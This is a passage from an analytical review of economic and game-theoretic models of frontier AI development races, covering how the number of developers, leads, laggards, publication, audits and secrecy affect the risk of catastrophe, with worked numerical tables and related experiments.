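Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also distinguish between splitting existing resources and adding new ones. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It can also make AGI safer when the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but it makes AGI more dangerous when the number is above it. A newcomer that brings its own money and chips changes both the number of firms and the total resources, so its effect may differ from that of a company splitting in two.

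Firms in this position would all gain from a rule that stopped all of them, even though none would stop alone. The same people can therefore sincerely call for regulation while spending billions on the race, as UChicago Harris points out. But such calls, like a developer's promise to pause if others do, are weak evidence of what a company would do under a rule.

### How much delay a racing lab will accept

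*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect of adding a developer. It models N equal labs during a "takeoff period" that starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a constant share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. Slower progress gives safety research more time to reduce the danger, but it also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous.

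In this model, a catastrophe at any lab wipes out every lab's future profits. If no catastrophe occurs, each lab has a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π for commercial leadership. The parameter κ measures how much finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075 per month, a one-year lead over a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 2.5.

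Whether a lab accepts one more month of delay depends on three quantities:

- **Less danger.** Let V be the amount by which the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if every lab takes another month. Each lab produces 1/N of the hazard, so a lab that delays alone removes only V/N.
- **Later profits.** Labs discount the future at a rate of r a month, so a month's delay costs r.
- **Worse odds.** When all labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of the prize, and a month's delay lowers that chance by κ(1/N)(1 − 1/N). As a fraction of the lab's expected payoff, this is a loss of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, Π/(Π + NB).

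The lab accepts the delay if V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, or equivalently if V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Gan calls the right-hand side of the second inequality the racing hurdle, and a higher hurdle generally means a faster race. Under a rule that delays every lab equally, the condition is only V ≥ r, because the rule removes the whole of V and leaves everyone's odds unchanged.

Adding a lab raises both parts of the racing hurdle, because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the hazard and has one more rival to take winning chances from. The prize's share of industry value falls as labs join, but not by enough to offset this. With r at 0.25% a month and π at one-half, the hurdle for three labs is 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, which is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

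| | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power used for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs racing | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs racing | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Five labs racing | 12.5 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Adding a fifth lab does not change the speed because four labs already use all the computing power the model allows for research. The 6% probability of catastrophe under a common rule applies to a near-halt in capability research. If the rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most a year, the probability would be 47%, compared with 53% for two labs racing without a rule.

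### What the numbers depend on

The inputs to these results are illustrative. Gan took the starting assumptions of 75% for three labs and 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend exactly half their computing power on capability research. The model predicts only what changes when the number of labs moves away from three, and that also depends on the starting point. If the risk at full speed is 25%, three racing labs have a hurdle of only 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5% to 10%. At such levels, no value of κ makes three labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, because impatience and the small share of the hazard that each lab counts would alone push them above half.

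The table also assumes that the total hazard at any speed is the same however many labs there are. Three labs that each spend half their computing power on capability research are together no more dangerous than two that do the same. This isolates a newcomer's effect on the other labs' incentives, but a real newcomer probably adds danger. Gan therefore tries a version in which each lab's hazard stays what it was in the three-lab case. A lab then counts the same share of its own hazard however many rivals it has, and the hurdle becomes 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π.

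With Gan's other numbers unchanged, this hurdle is about 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, another competitor makes each lab a little more willing to wait, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what the industry stands to lose. The total risk still rises with each added lab in Gan's calculations, which cover one to five labs, because there are more sources of danger. Adding a developer can therefore raise the total risk even if no lab becomes more reckless, so it would be a mistake to judge a newcomer's effect only by how the others respond.

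The contest for the prize and the shared hazard reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger it creates has little reason to hold back. With three labs, removing the contest would reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. If the contest remained but each lab counted the whole hazard from its own research, the probability would be 33%. Gan finds that the contest accounts for most of the gap between racing and a common rule when the risk at full speed is 75%, but for less than half of it, on average, when that risk is 25%.

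### When one lab slows down alone

If one of Gan's three labs cuts its research to the level of the common rule while the other two remain free to choose, those two also slow down, but only from spending 50% of their computing power on research to spending 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that would result if all three labs made the same cut. When one lab makes a milder cut, to 10% of its computing power, the share is only slightly higher, at 30% of the gain from a common rule at that level.

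That is still a large effect for one company, and it conflicts with the view that a lone pause is useless. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, too, competitors slow down when a firm credibly commits to more caution, though the cautious firm puts itself at a disadvantage. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge by all three labs to slow down wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in that model choose one speed for the whole period and can't retaliate, so it leaves out the repeated play that might sustain such a pledge.

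How rivals respond to a lab falling back also depends on the number of labs. When one lab falls back a little, the others become more likely to win. A lab that was already fairly likely to win then has less to gain from going faster, so it slows down, while a lab with a small chance has more to gain, so it speeds up. In Gan's model, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business each lab keeps whoever wins, where N is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. The prize must be worth more than three times that business with three labs, eight times with four and fifteen times with five.

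Gan assumes a prize worth exactly three times as much, so with three labs, a small slowdown by one has no effect on the others, though a large one does slow them down. With four labs, a small slowdown by one would give the others a reason to speed up, unless they were already racing as fast as they could. Setting an example is therefore most promising between two developers and becomes less promising with each developer added.

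### Publishing research and auditing safety

In Gan's model, the number of labs stops mattering if every lab publishes its capability research immediately. All labs then work from the same frontier, so none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances everyone's models, which hastens the shared finish and raises the shared hazard in the same proportion. A lab deciding whether to do more research therefore faces the same trade-off as the whole industry, V against r, however many labs there are.

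This condition is hard to meet. A lab that publishes late gets a head start, and research that it keeps private restores the incentive to race. Publishing a finished model's weights, as many Chinese developers do, reveals only part of how they made it. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use published findings without publishing their own. The only hazard in the model is loss of control over AI, so it leaves out the harm that criminals or terrorists might do with openly available methods.

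Safety audits have a weaker effect in the model. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that doesn't limit speed. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because every lab still gains as much as before from going faster. But audits could lead labs to do more safety work. If all three labs raised the safety share of their computing power from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by raising their capability research from 50% to 75%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability would be about 4%.

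A fall of 21 percentage points would be valuable even if the race continued at full speed. But Gan assumed the increase in safety work without estimating whether the accord would produce it, and did not model how well the audits would work.

### When developers copy whoever is winning

Developers in the models above calculate their best choice, but in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) they imitate others who have done better, so successful behaviour spreads. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything. Han and colleagues concentrate on a short race in which the final prize is worth far more than any profits along the way. A safe developer then wins only if every developer is safe, because a single unsafe one reaches the prize first.

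The teams as a group do better when all are safe if the risk p is above 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. If unsafe teams are 1.5 times as fast, this threshold is 33%, regardless of the number of teams. The risk must be much higher for safe behaviour to spread. Han and colleagues compare the average payoffs of safe and unsafe teams across groups with every possible mix of the two. A safe team gets something only if every team in its group is safe, and then they all share the prize. An unsafe team shares the prize only with the other unsafe teams. Safe teams have the higher average payoff if p is above 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where N is the number of teams and H is the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/N.

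| Teams | Risk above which all-safe is better for the group | Risk above which safe behaviour spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 78% |
| 3 | 33% | 88% |
| 5 | 33% | 94% |
| 10 | 33% | 98% |

Between the two thresholds, teams would be better off if all were safe, but they drift into unsafe behaviour. This range widens quickly as teams are added. Teams fare no better if they start safe and become unsafe once another team does, because the race is too short for their response to matter. The thresholds also stay the same if safe teams share the damage from a setback, because safe teams that face an unsafe one have almost nothing to lose.

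In a long race, where yearly profits matter more than the final prize, safe behaviour spreads more easily. Adding teams again widens the gap between the behaviour that spreads and the behaviour that is best for the teams as a group, but in this case the teams are too cautious, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking. The effect of a newcomer thus depends partly on whether developers think the race will end soon. Han and colleagues' conclusion about long races is based only on the developers' own payoffs, so it doesn't show that more risk would be good for the public.

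### A test with language models

Pham and colleagues based their game for groups of two to five language models on the payoff rules of Han and colleagues. Unsafe play did not rise steadily as groups grew from three to five players. They ran no comparable two-player test, so their results don't show the effect of going from two players to three, the step where people in coordination experiments had the most trouble.

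The game was also a weak test of the theory. In most of the other models, adding a developer matters because each one then bears, or takes into account, a smaller part of the danger it creates, but this game had no shared danger. Group size also hardly changed the immediate temptation to play unsafe. If all the others played safe, a player gained 1.38 a round by playing unsafe in a group of three, 1.33 in a group of four and 1.29 in a group of five.

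It is also unclear whether the players understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Wording had a much larger effect than group size. Changing the description of the company's executive from very cautious to very willing to take risks raised the rate of unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, while the largest difference between group sizes was about 11 points. The experiment therefore provides little evidence for or against the predictions that adding a developer increases danger.

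### Which assumptions drive the predictions

The models differ mainly in what they assume a newcomer brings. A company that hires researchers from the existing developers and competes with them for the same chips roughly fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, in which the pool of resources is fixed. One that arrives with its own money and staff, as Meituan did, is closer to Gan's version in which every lab adds its own hazard. Both predict more danger overall. Polborn's more hopeful result requires a newcomer that adds no danger of its own, which seems plausible only if all developers' AI systems would fail in the same way at the same level of capability.

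Most of these models also treat the newcomer as equal to the others, so they fit the arrival of another frontier developer better than that of a laggard. Apart from Han and colleagues' game, they let developers choose only once, so developers can't retaliate. Fudenberg and Koh's model lets firms respond to each other continuously, but it includes only two firms. The predictions below therefore mostly concern how dangerous a race is without an agreement. That danger affects how much developers would gain from an agreement, but it doesn't determine whether they could keep to one.

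| Model | Effect of another developer | Assumption behind the result |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown or known to all | More danger, or none if capability matters enough and is unknown | A team's own risk-taking is less likely to matter, or the runner-up is closer |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own capability | More danger if capability matters little, less if it matters a lot | Only weak teams take risks, and the strongest team wins |
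| Polborn | Slightly less danger beyond two | Only the most reckless player affects the danger, and newcomers are no keener to win |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Faster arrival and more danger | Firms split a fixed pool of resources and move it from safety to speed |
| Gan, same total hazard | Each lab races harder, up to a limit | Each lab counts a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals to beat |
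| Gan, same hazard per lab | Each lab may slow down beyond three, but total danger rises | Every newcomer adds its own hazard |
| Gan, all capability research published at once | None | Nobody can get ahead, and each lab faces the industry's own trade-off |
| Han and colleagues, short race | Safe behaviour survives only at higher levels of risk | One unsafe team beats any number of safe ones |
| Pham and colleagues, three to five language models | No steady effect | The penalty falls only on the winner, and payoffs change with group size |

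## Do developers who are behind have less reason to hold back?

A developer that expects to benefit little if its rival wins has little to lose in a catastrophe, so it may take risks that the leader would refuse. But being behind can also make a developer give up, because extra speed no longer brings it much closer to winning. Which happens depends on how far behind it is, what it must sacrifice to go faster, and what it would get if the leader succeeded.

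### A laggard with little to lose

Suppose a developer values winning at 100, a rival's safe win at 10, and a catastrophe at 0. Speeding up adds 3 percentage points to the developer's chance of winning but creates a 5% chance of catastrophe.

| Developer | Chance of winning | Value of a rival's safe win | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 90% | 10 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
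| Laggard | 10% | 10 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| Laggard with a stake | 10% | 60 | 64.0 | 61.9 |

With a stake of 10, the laggard expects 19.0 if it holds back (0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 10) and 20.6 if it speeds up (0.95 × (0.13 × 100 + 0.87 × 10)). Speeding up improves a developer's chance of winning, which adds about 2.6 to the expected payoff for leader and laggard alike. The danger reduces that payoff by 5% of what the developer would expect from holding back, which is about 4.6 for the leader but only 1 for the laggard.

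In the last row, the laggard is no closer to winning, but it holds back because it now has something to lose. It starts to hold back when a rival's safe win is worth about 32 to it. The laggard's stake in the leader's success therefore matters more than its position. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, in which officials accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because they consider falling behind a rival unacceptable.

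Roussel and colleagues model two states, and in a case they call "Subversion", the leader pauses while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would have a 90% chance of winning if both paused, and there is little uncertainty about the technology. By racing alone, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. If the laggard values its rival's safe win a tenth as much as its own, their formula implies that it will race unless a catastrophe would be at least 3.2 times as bad as winning is good. If it values its rival's safe win six-tenths as much, the threshold falls to about 0.9 times.

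### Why some laggards give up

Economists who study patent races have long predicted that laggards will slow down or quit, a pattern they call the discouragement effect. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) is an early account. In its simplest model, two firms pay for research as long as they stay in the race, and a firm's chance of a discovery grows with its experience. The prize is large enough to support only one firm.

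The firm that started first then stays in and the other drops out immediately, however small the head start. Both can foresee that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a rival. After that, the follower could only lose money by competing. The follower competes only if it has some chance of taking the lead, perhaps through a lucky breakthrough or because the leader is slow to notice its progress. If such chances exist, firms that are nearly level compete hard and those far behind drop out.

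Harris and Vickers (1987) found in *Racing with Uncertainty* that the leader tries harder than the follower and that effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987) similarly found in *Dynamic R&D Competition* that both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

These results differ from the example partly because research costs money. In the example, the laggard gained only 1.6 by speeding up, so a cost of 2 would have deterred it. The example also assumed that speeding up raised every developer's chance of winning by the same 3 percentage points, although extra speed probably matters most in a close race. In Gan's model, a head start instead multiplies a developer's odds of winning. The next table applies that idea to the example, using the multiplier that raises a laggard's chance from 10% to 13%. A rival's safe win is again worth 10.

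| Chance of winning | Chance after speeding up | Payoff from holding back | Payoff from speeding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| 10% | 13% | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| 40% | 47% | 46.0 | 49.9 |
| 90% | 92% | 91.0 | 88.5 |

The developer with a 1% chance of winning now holds back even though speed costs it no money, and the developer close behind the leader has the most to gain from speeding up. Many of the developers behind today may be that close. The Chinese developers are estimated to be four to nine months behind. At Gan's illustrative rate, a developer that far behind a single rival would still have a 34% to 43% chance of winning.

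A developer that is far behind may also gamble instead of quitting. *Two Ways to the Top* models a follower that can take the lead with a single success in either standard research or a "crazy" technology. Standard research becomes more expensive the further behind the follower is, but the cost of the crazy technology doesn't depend on the gap, so the follower switches to it once the gap is large enough. An AI developer might similarly try a training method that its rivals consider too dangerous.

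### How much danger a laggard adds

The example assumed that speeding up is equally dangerous whoever does it. If speeding up is dangerous only when the developer that does it wins, the laggard adds about 0.7 percentage points of risk by speeding up (5% of 13%) and the leader adds about 4.7. The laggard is then harder to restrain, because it would hold back only if a rival's safe win were worth at least 78 to it, but there is also much less need to restrain it. Likewise, in Roussel and colleagues' model, the risk of catastrophe is 5% when the laggard races while the leader pauses, compared with 15% when both race.

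In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends only on the leader, so the follower doesn't need to hold back while it is behind. In their equilibrium with restraint, the follower races to catch up while the leader waits or advances slowly. Once the follower has caught up, both advance no faster than safety research allows.

If that is roughly right, an agreement could leave laggards unrestricted until they reach some limit of ability. The limit would have to be lower for dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as help with biological weapons. The leader also loses more of its lead during a pause if a laggard is fast, so it may end the pause sooner.

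### How people behave when they are behind

Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested the discouragement effect with 94 people in 470 two-player races. In each round, a player could invest nothing, a little or a lot, and the first to reach 16 points won a prize. Theory predicted that a player who was two or more points behind would stop investing and that the leader would then invest less. Many players who were behind kept investing, though much less than players who were level. On a scale from 0 to 2, average effort was about 1.7 for players who were level, 1.5 for leaders and 0.9 for followers. Players who started in front won about 95% of the time.

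An earlier experiment gave the theory less support. Zizzo (2002), in a paper also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, tested Harris and Vickers' model and found that leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. Kassab and Xie also describe an experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to cooperate on research. Those who started level were more likely to cooperate than those who started unequal, but they stopped cooperating as they neared the finish. None of these races involved a possible disaster, so they are better evidence on whether followers give up than on whether they take dangerous risks.

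Domingos and Han did include risk in the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed 172 pairs of people recruited online. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. After at least five rounds, the player in front won a prize of 100, far more than anyone could earn along the way. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

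Before collecting data, the researchers registered their predictions that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People chose the unsafe option about 56% of the time at both risk levels, and 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, a condition the researchers added later.

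The result in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which is more likely to turn up patterns by chance. The clearest pattern was copying, as the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled after the opponent had made one. The evidence on falling behind is much weaker. After a round in which both had played safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose it again.

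The design should have favoured a strong effect, because only a winner could suffer the setback. A player who was sure to lose risked nothing by playing unsafe. However, players who were behind had got there through their own earlier choices, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their position from the habits that led to it. Domingos and Han warn against reading the associations as causal.

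The experiment is useful for forming hypotheses about real companies, but it can't show how likely a lagging company is to cut corners. Its players had equal means, competed for a bonus of at most £5, and had no investors or regulators to answer to. Only a player who made unsafe choices risked a setback. The finding that people match a rival's risk-taking is safer to rely on, though it too came from the exploratory analysis.

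### Developers with many rivals

Developers can be unequal in influence as well as in capability. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated up to about a thousand developers in a network. Each raced only against its neighbours and tended to copy neighbours who earned more. All were equally capable, but in some networks a few "hubs" had far more neighbours than the rest. When the race was short, safe behaviour survived at lower levels of risk in these networks than in networks where every developer had the same number of neighbours.

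The best-connected developers, or hubs, can earn more because they take part in more races, so others copy them. In short races, making the hubs permanently safe led many of the others to become safe too. In long races, making only the largest hub permanently safe was usually enough to make all the others safe too, even where the risk was so low that the developers would have done better by going faster.

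The benefit almost disappeared when Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of neighbours. The result therefore depends on well-connected developers being visibly more successful, and it does not directly support the idea that a capability gap helps restraint. It suggests that laggards may become more careful if they see a successful leader being careful, although real laggards can copy a leader's technology without its precautions.

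### Giving laggards a stake

The most direct way to give a laggard a stake is to promise it part of the winner's gains. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' race model to study a related promise, in which developers commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. In Armstrong's model, two fully hostile teams that know each other's capability have a 67% chance of disaster if dropping all precautions is just enough to make up for the largest possible gap in capability. If the winner had to give a third of its prize to the loser, the chance in the model would fall to about 42%. This only works if the laggard receives the money, so a gift to charity might do little to change a rival company's behaviour.

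A leader may not want to make such a promise. In the example at the start of this section, the laggard would hold back only if the winner gave up at least 17 of its 100. That would reduce the leader's expected payoff from 91.0 to 77.4. The leader would do better to promise nothing, since it could expect 83.9 even if the laggard sped up. The public might still think the promise worthwhile, because it would also suffer from a catastrophe.

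Paying the laggard only if it holds back would be much cheaper. The laggard gains 1.6 by speeding up, so a payment of 2 would be enough and would leave the leader with 89.0. Some environmental treaties use side payments of this kind. But someone has to verify that the laggard is holding back, whereas a share in the winner's profits gives it a reason to hold back even when nobody can check.

Access to the leader's technology could also give a laggard something to lose, depending on what the leader shares. Letting the laggard use the best models gives it some of their benefits without necessarily bringing it much closer to winning. Licensing the research behind those models narrows the gap, and Grossman and Shapiro's result suggests that both firms would then try harder.

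In Kassab and Xie's experiment, players gained an extra point from each other's research whenever both invested. After rounds when this happened, followers invested about 1 more on a scale from 0 to 2. Some of that difference probably reflects the kind of player, since only followers who were already investing could receive the extra point. Still, licensing might turn a distant laggard into a close second, which has more to gain from speeding up. Gan's case of full and immediate publication avoids this problem.

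A laggard has a reason to support a pause if it is allowed to catch up, as in Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium. If the leader stops completely, a laggard that can match the leader's former speed closes a nine-month gap in nine months. If the leader continues at half speed, that takes eighteen months, and longer if the laggard has fewer chips. But the leader has to be willing to give up its lead, and each laggard that catches up adds another developer at the frontier. Monitoring would need to be most reliable as the developers draw level, because a sudden acceleration by one of them could then do the most to determine who wins.

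## Does a comfortable lead make it easier to hold back?

The usual argument for wanting a clear leader is that a developer that is a year ahead can spend six months on extra testing and still come first. The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports this argument, because its most capable team takes only as much risk as it needs to stay in front. But a leader can also keep going and turn a one-year lead into two. Its choice depends largely on whether it would gain anything from a longer lead.

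### When a longer lead means more profit

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a longer lead always has some value. Each of the two firms has a capability equal to the sum of its past speeds, which range from zero to one. Safety research raises a safety threshold at a fixed rate g below one, so a firm at full speed eventually passes the threshold and exposes both firms to a hazard. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

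In the form of restraint that Fudenberg and Koh call "pacing", the follower races while the leader pauses (sometimes after racing a little further) until either the safety threshold or its rival catches up. Once the leader is level with the threshold, it advances at speed g, and the rival does the same after drawing level. The follower has an extra reason to hurry, because the leader is less willing to wait for a slow rival.

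Comparing the present value of profits from pacing and racing shows when pacing can last. A profit that starts at 1, grows at rate x and is discounted at rate r is worth 1/(r − x) today. If both firms pace from the safety threshold, profits grow at g(α − β) and there is no hazard, so each firm's profits are worth 1/(r − g(α − β)). If both race, profits grow at α − β, but the hazard λ acts like extra discounting, so each firm's profits are worth 1/(r + λ − (α − β)). Pacing is worth at least as much as racing if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the growth that the firms give up by pacing together. If the hazard rises as the frontier gets further ahead of safety, the same condition applies to the effective hazard, meaning the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount.

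A firm gives up more by pacing if its rival races, because its own growth falls by (1 − g)α and it gains nothing from a slower rival. Racing therefore remains the best reply to racing until the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α, the upper cutoff. Below the lower cutoff, only mutual racing is an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Above the upper cutoff, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium, but mutual pacing still is.

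The table uses one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative sets of values (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3, g = ½), with the hazard simplified to be constant above the safety threshold. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, and mutual pacing is worth 0.400 to each firm. The last column compares waiting immediately with racing forever for a leader at the safety threshold. A lead of 1 is the distance a racing firm gains on a paused one in one unit of time.

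| Hazard | Value to each firm if both race | What can last | Largest lead the leader will give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | Racing only | None |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | Racing or pacing | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | Racing or pacing | 0.29 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | Pacing only | Any |

A leader with a lead of 0.1 gets 0.345 from racing when the hazard is 0.9. If it slows to speed g until the follower catches up, and both then pace, it gets 0.370. But if the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader gets only 0.340, less than if it had never slowed down. Its decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

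With a lead above 0.29, the same leader would race even if it trusted the follower completely. The follower would take longer to arrive, so the leader would have to give up growth alone for longer before gaining the benefits of mutual pacing. In the middle region, a comfortable lead therefore makes a leader less willing to hold back. The leader is also unwilling to wait if safety research is too far behind, because existing models remain dangerous throughout a long pause.

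Faster safety research makes waiting more attractive. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.7 would be enough to rule out mutual racing. But safety research in the model advances at the same rate whatever the firms do, so a leader can use its lead to wait for that research but not to speed it up. A real developer could move researchers and chips from capabilities work to safety research during a pause, which would make the pause more valuable than it is in the model.

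A lead still favours restraint in one respect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can hold off the danger by waiting, until its rival catches up. Waiting does not reduce the danger in Tan's model, where the players are evenly matched and either can deploy if the other waits.

### Models that rivals can't see

The analysis so far assumes that each firm can see exactly how capable its rival is. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay, L, between building a model internally and deploying it. Rivals learn about the model only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to earn profits and create danger. If one firm secretly starts racing, its rival therefore keeps pacing until it notices, and by then the first firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival can then race too, but it can't close that gap.

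With the same values, pacing can survive a delay of up to about 0.61 units of time at a hazard of 0.9, but only about 0.20 at a hazard of 0.7. Above a hazard of 1, no delay is long enough to make cheating worthwhile, and below 0.5, pacing fails even without a delay. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when firms see some danger, but not enough to stop them racing on their own.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example by admitting outside evaluators such as METR, which assesses the risks of AI models. This would shorten the delay even if a model's release were still months away. The evaluators would need to see models in training as well as finished ones, since a developer could otherwise build up its lead before anyone outside knew there was a model to inspect.

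### Are close races more dangerous?

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reaches a more favourable conclusion about large leads. It adds luck to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Two states again trade safety against performance, but the better performer isn't certain to win, and its chance of winning depends on how decisive the race is. A performance advantage of 0.2 gives a state a 55% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, and an 88% chance if it is 10.

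When both states know each other's capabilities and the race is almost perfectly decisive, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, a capability lead of 0.09 gives a safety level of 10%, a lead of 0.45 gives 50%, and a lead of 0.9 or more gives full precautions. Winning by more brings no extra reward in this model, so the leader uses whatever lead it doesn't need for safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits keep growing with the lead, which gives the leader a reason to extend it instead. A state that wants to be first to a decisive weapon may resemble the first case, but a company selling access to its AI models is closer to the second.

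Knowledge of a rival's capability can increase or reduce the danger. States compete less when they discover they are far apart, but cut precautions sharply when they discover they are close. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, secrecy is safer if decisiveness is above 6 and openness is safer below that. They illustrate both effects with Cold War cases. Soviet boasting in 1957 helped convince the United States that it was far behind in long-range missiles, and it rushed to build them. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. When the Soviet Union openly launched the first satellite in October 1957, the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These few chosen cases help illustrate the mechanism but can't test it.

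This conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness less than it seems to, because in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model each state chooses a safety level once and has no agreement to enforce. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information may play a different role when states can make their restraint depend on what a rival does. Publishing capabilities could therefore intensify a close race if developers have not yet agreed to hold back, but could sustain an agreement that already exists.

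*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) disputes that close races are always the dangerous ones. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk. Each state values a disaster at −1, a rival's victory at −e (where e is enmity) and its own victory at 0.

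Suppose a laggard will certainly lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 60% chance of losing. If winning is worth 0, a disaster −1, and losing −e, then deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.6e and waiting is worth −e, so the laggard deploys if e is above 0.25. If its technology is so weak that its chance of winning is only 2%, with the same risk of disaster, it deploys only if e is above 0.83. A laggard that catches up has less need to gamble, because it can deploy equally powerful technology more safely or wait in the hope of mastering the technology first.

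Stafford and colleagues find that the most dangerous position is some way behind a bitter rival but close enough to have a chance of winning. They compare it to a runner who can win only by cutting a corner, while runners far behind give up and those level with the leader can win honestly. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak, however, a close race is more dangerous. They find the same pattern with three states, and in some cases the safest arrangement is two leaders and one laggard.

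| | Emery-Xu and colleagues, capabilities known | Stafford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard far behind | Safer | Safer |
| Capable laggard, high enmity | Safer than a close race | More dangerous than a close race |
| Rivals level | Most dangerous | Most dangerous only if enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is weak |

The disagreement comes from different assumptions about what a laggard gains by catching up. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it gains the knowledge to deploy a given technology more safely. In the other model, it gains only performance, and precautions require the same sacrifice however capable a state is. AI developers learn to handle systems of a given strength better with time, but stronger systems can also have dangers that weaker ones didn't. If developers who catch up deploy the strongest system they can, the calming effect disappears.

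### How large are the leads?

Leads among the top American developers are short. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, 161 to 160, according to ProPakistani.

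In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) describes a run of autumn releases in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns in the lead, and notes that the same companies were calling for a slowdown. Their behaviour fits the view that developers prefer to extend a lead, but none of them had a comfortable one, so we can infer little from it about what they would do with a year's lead.

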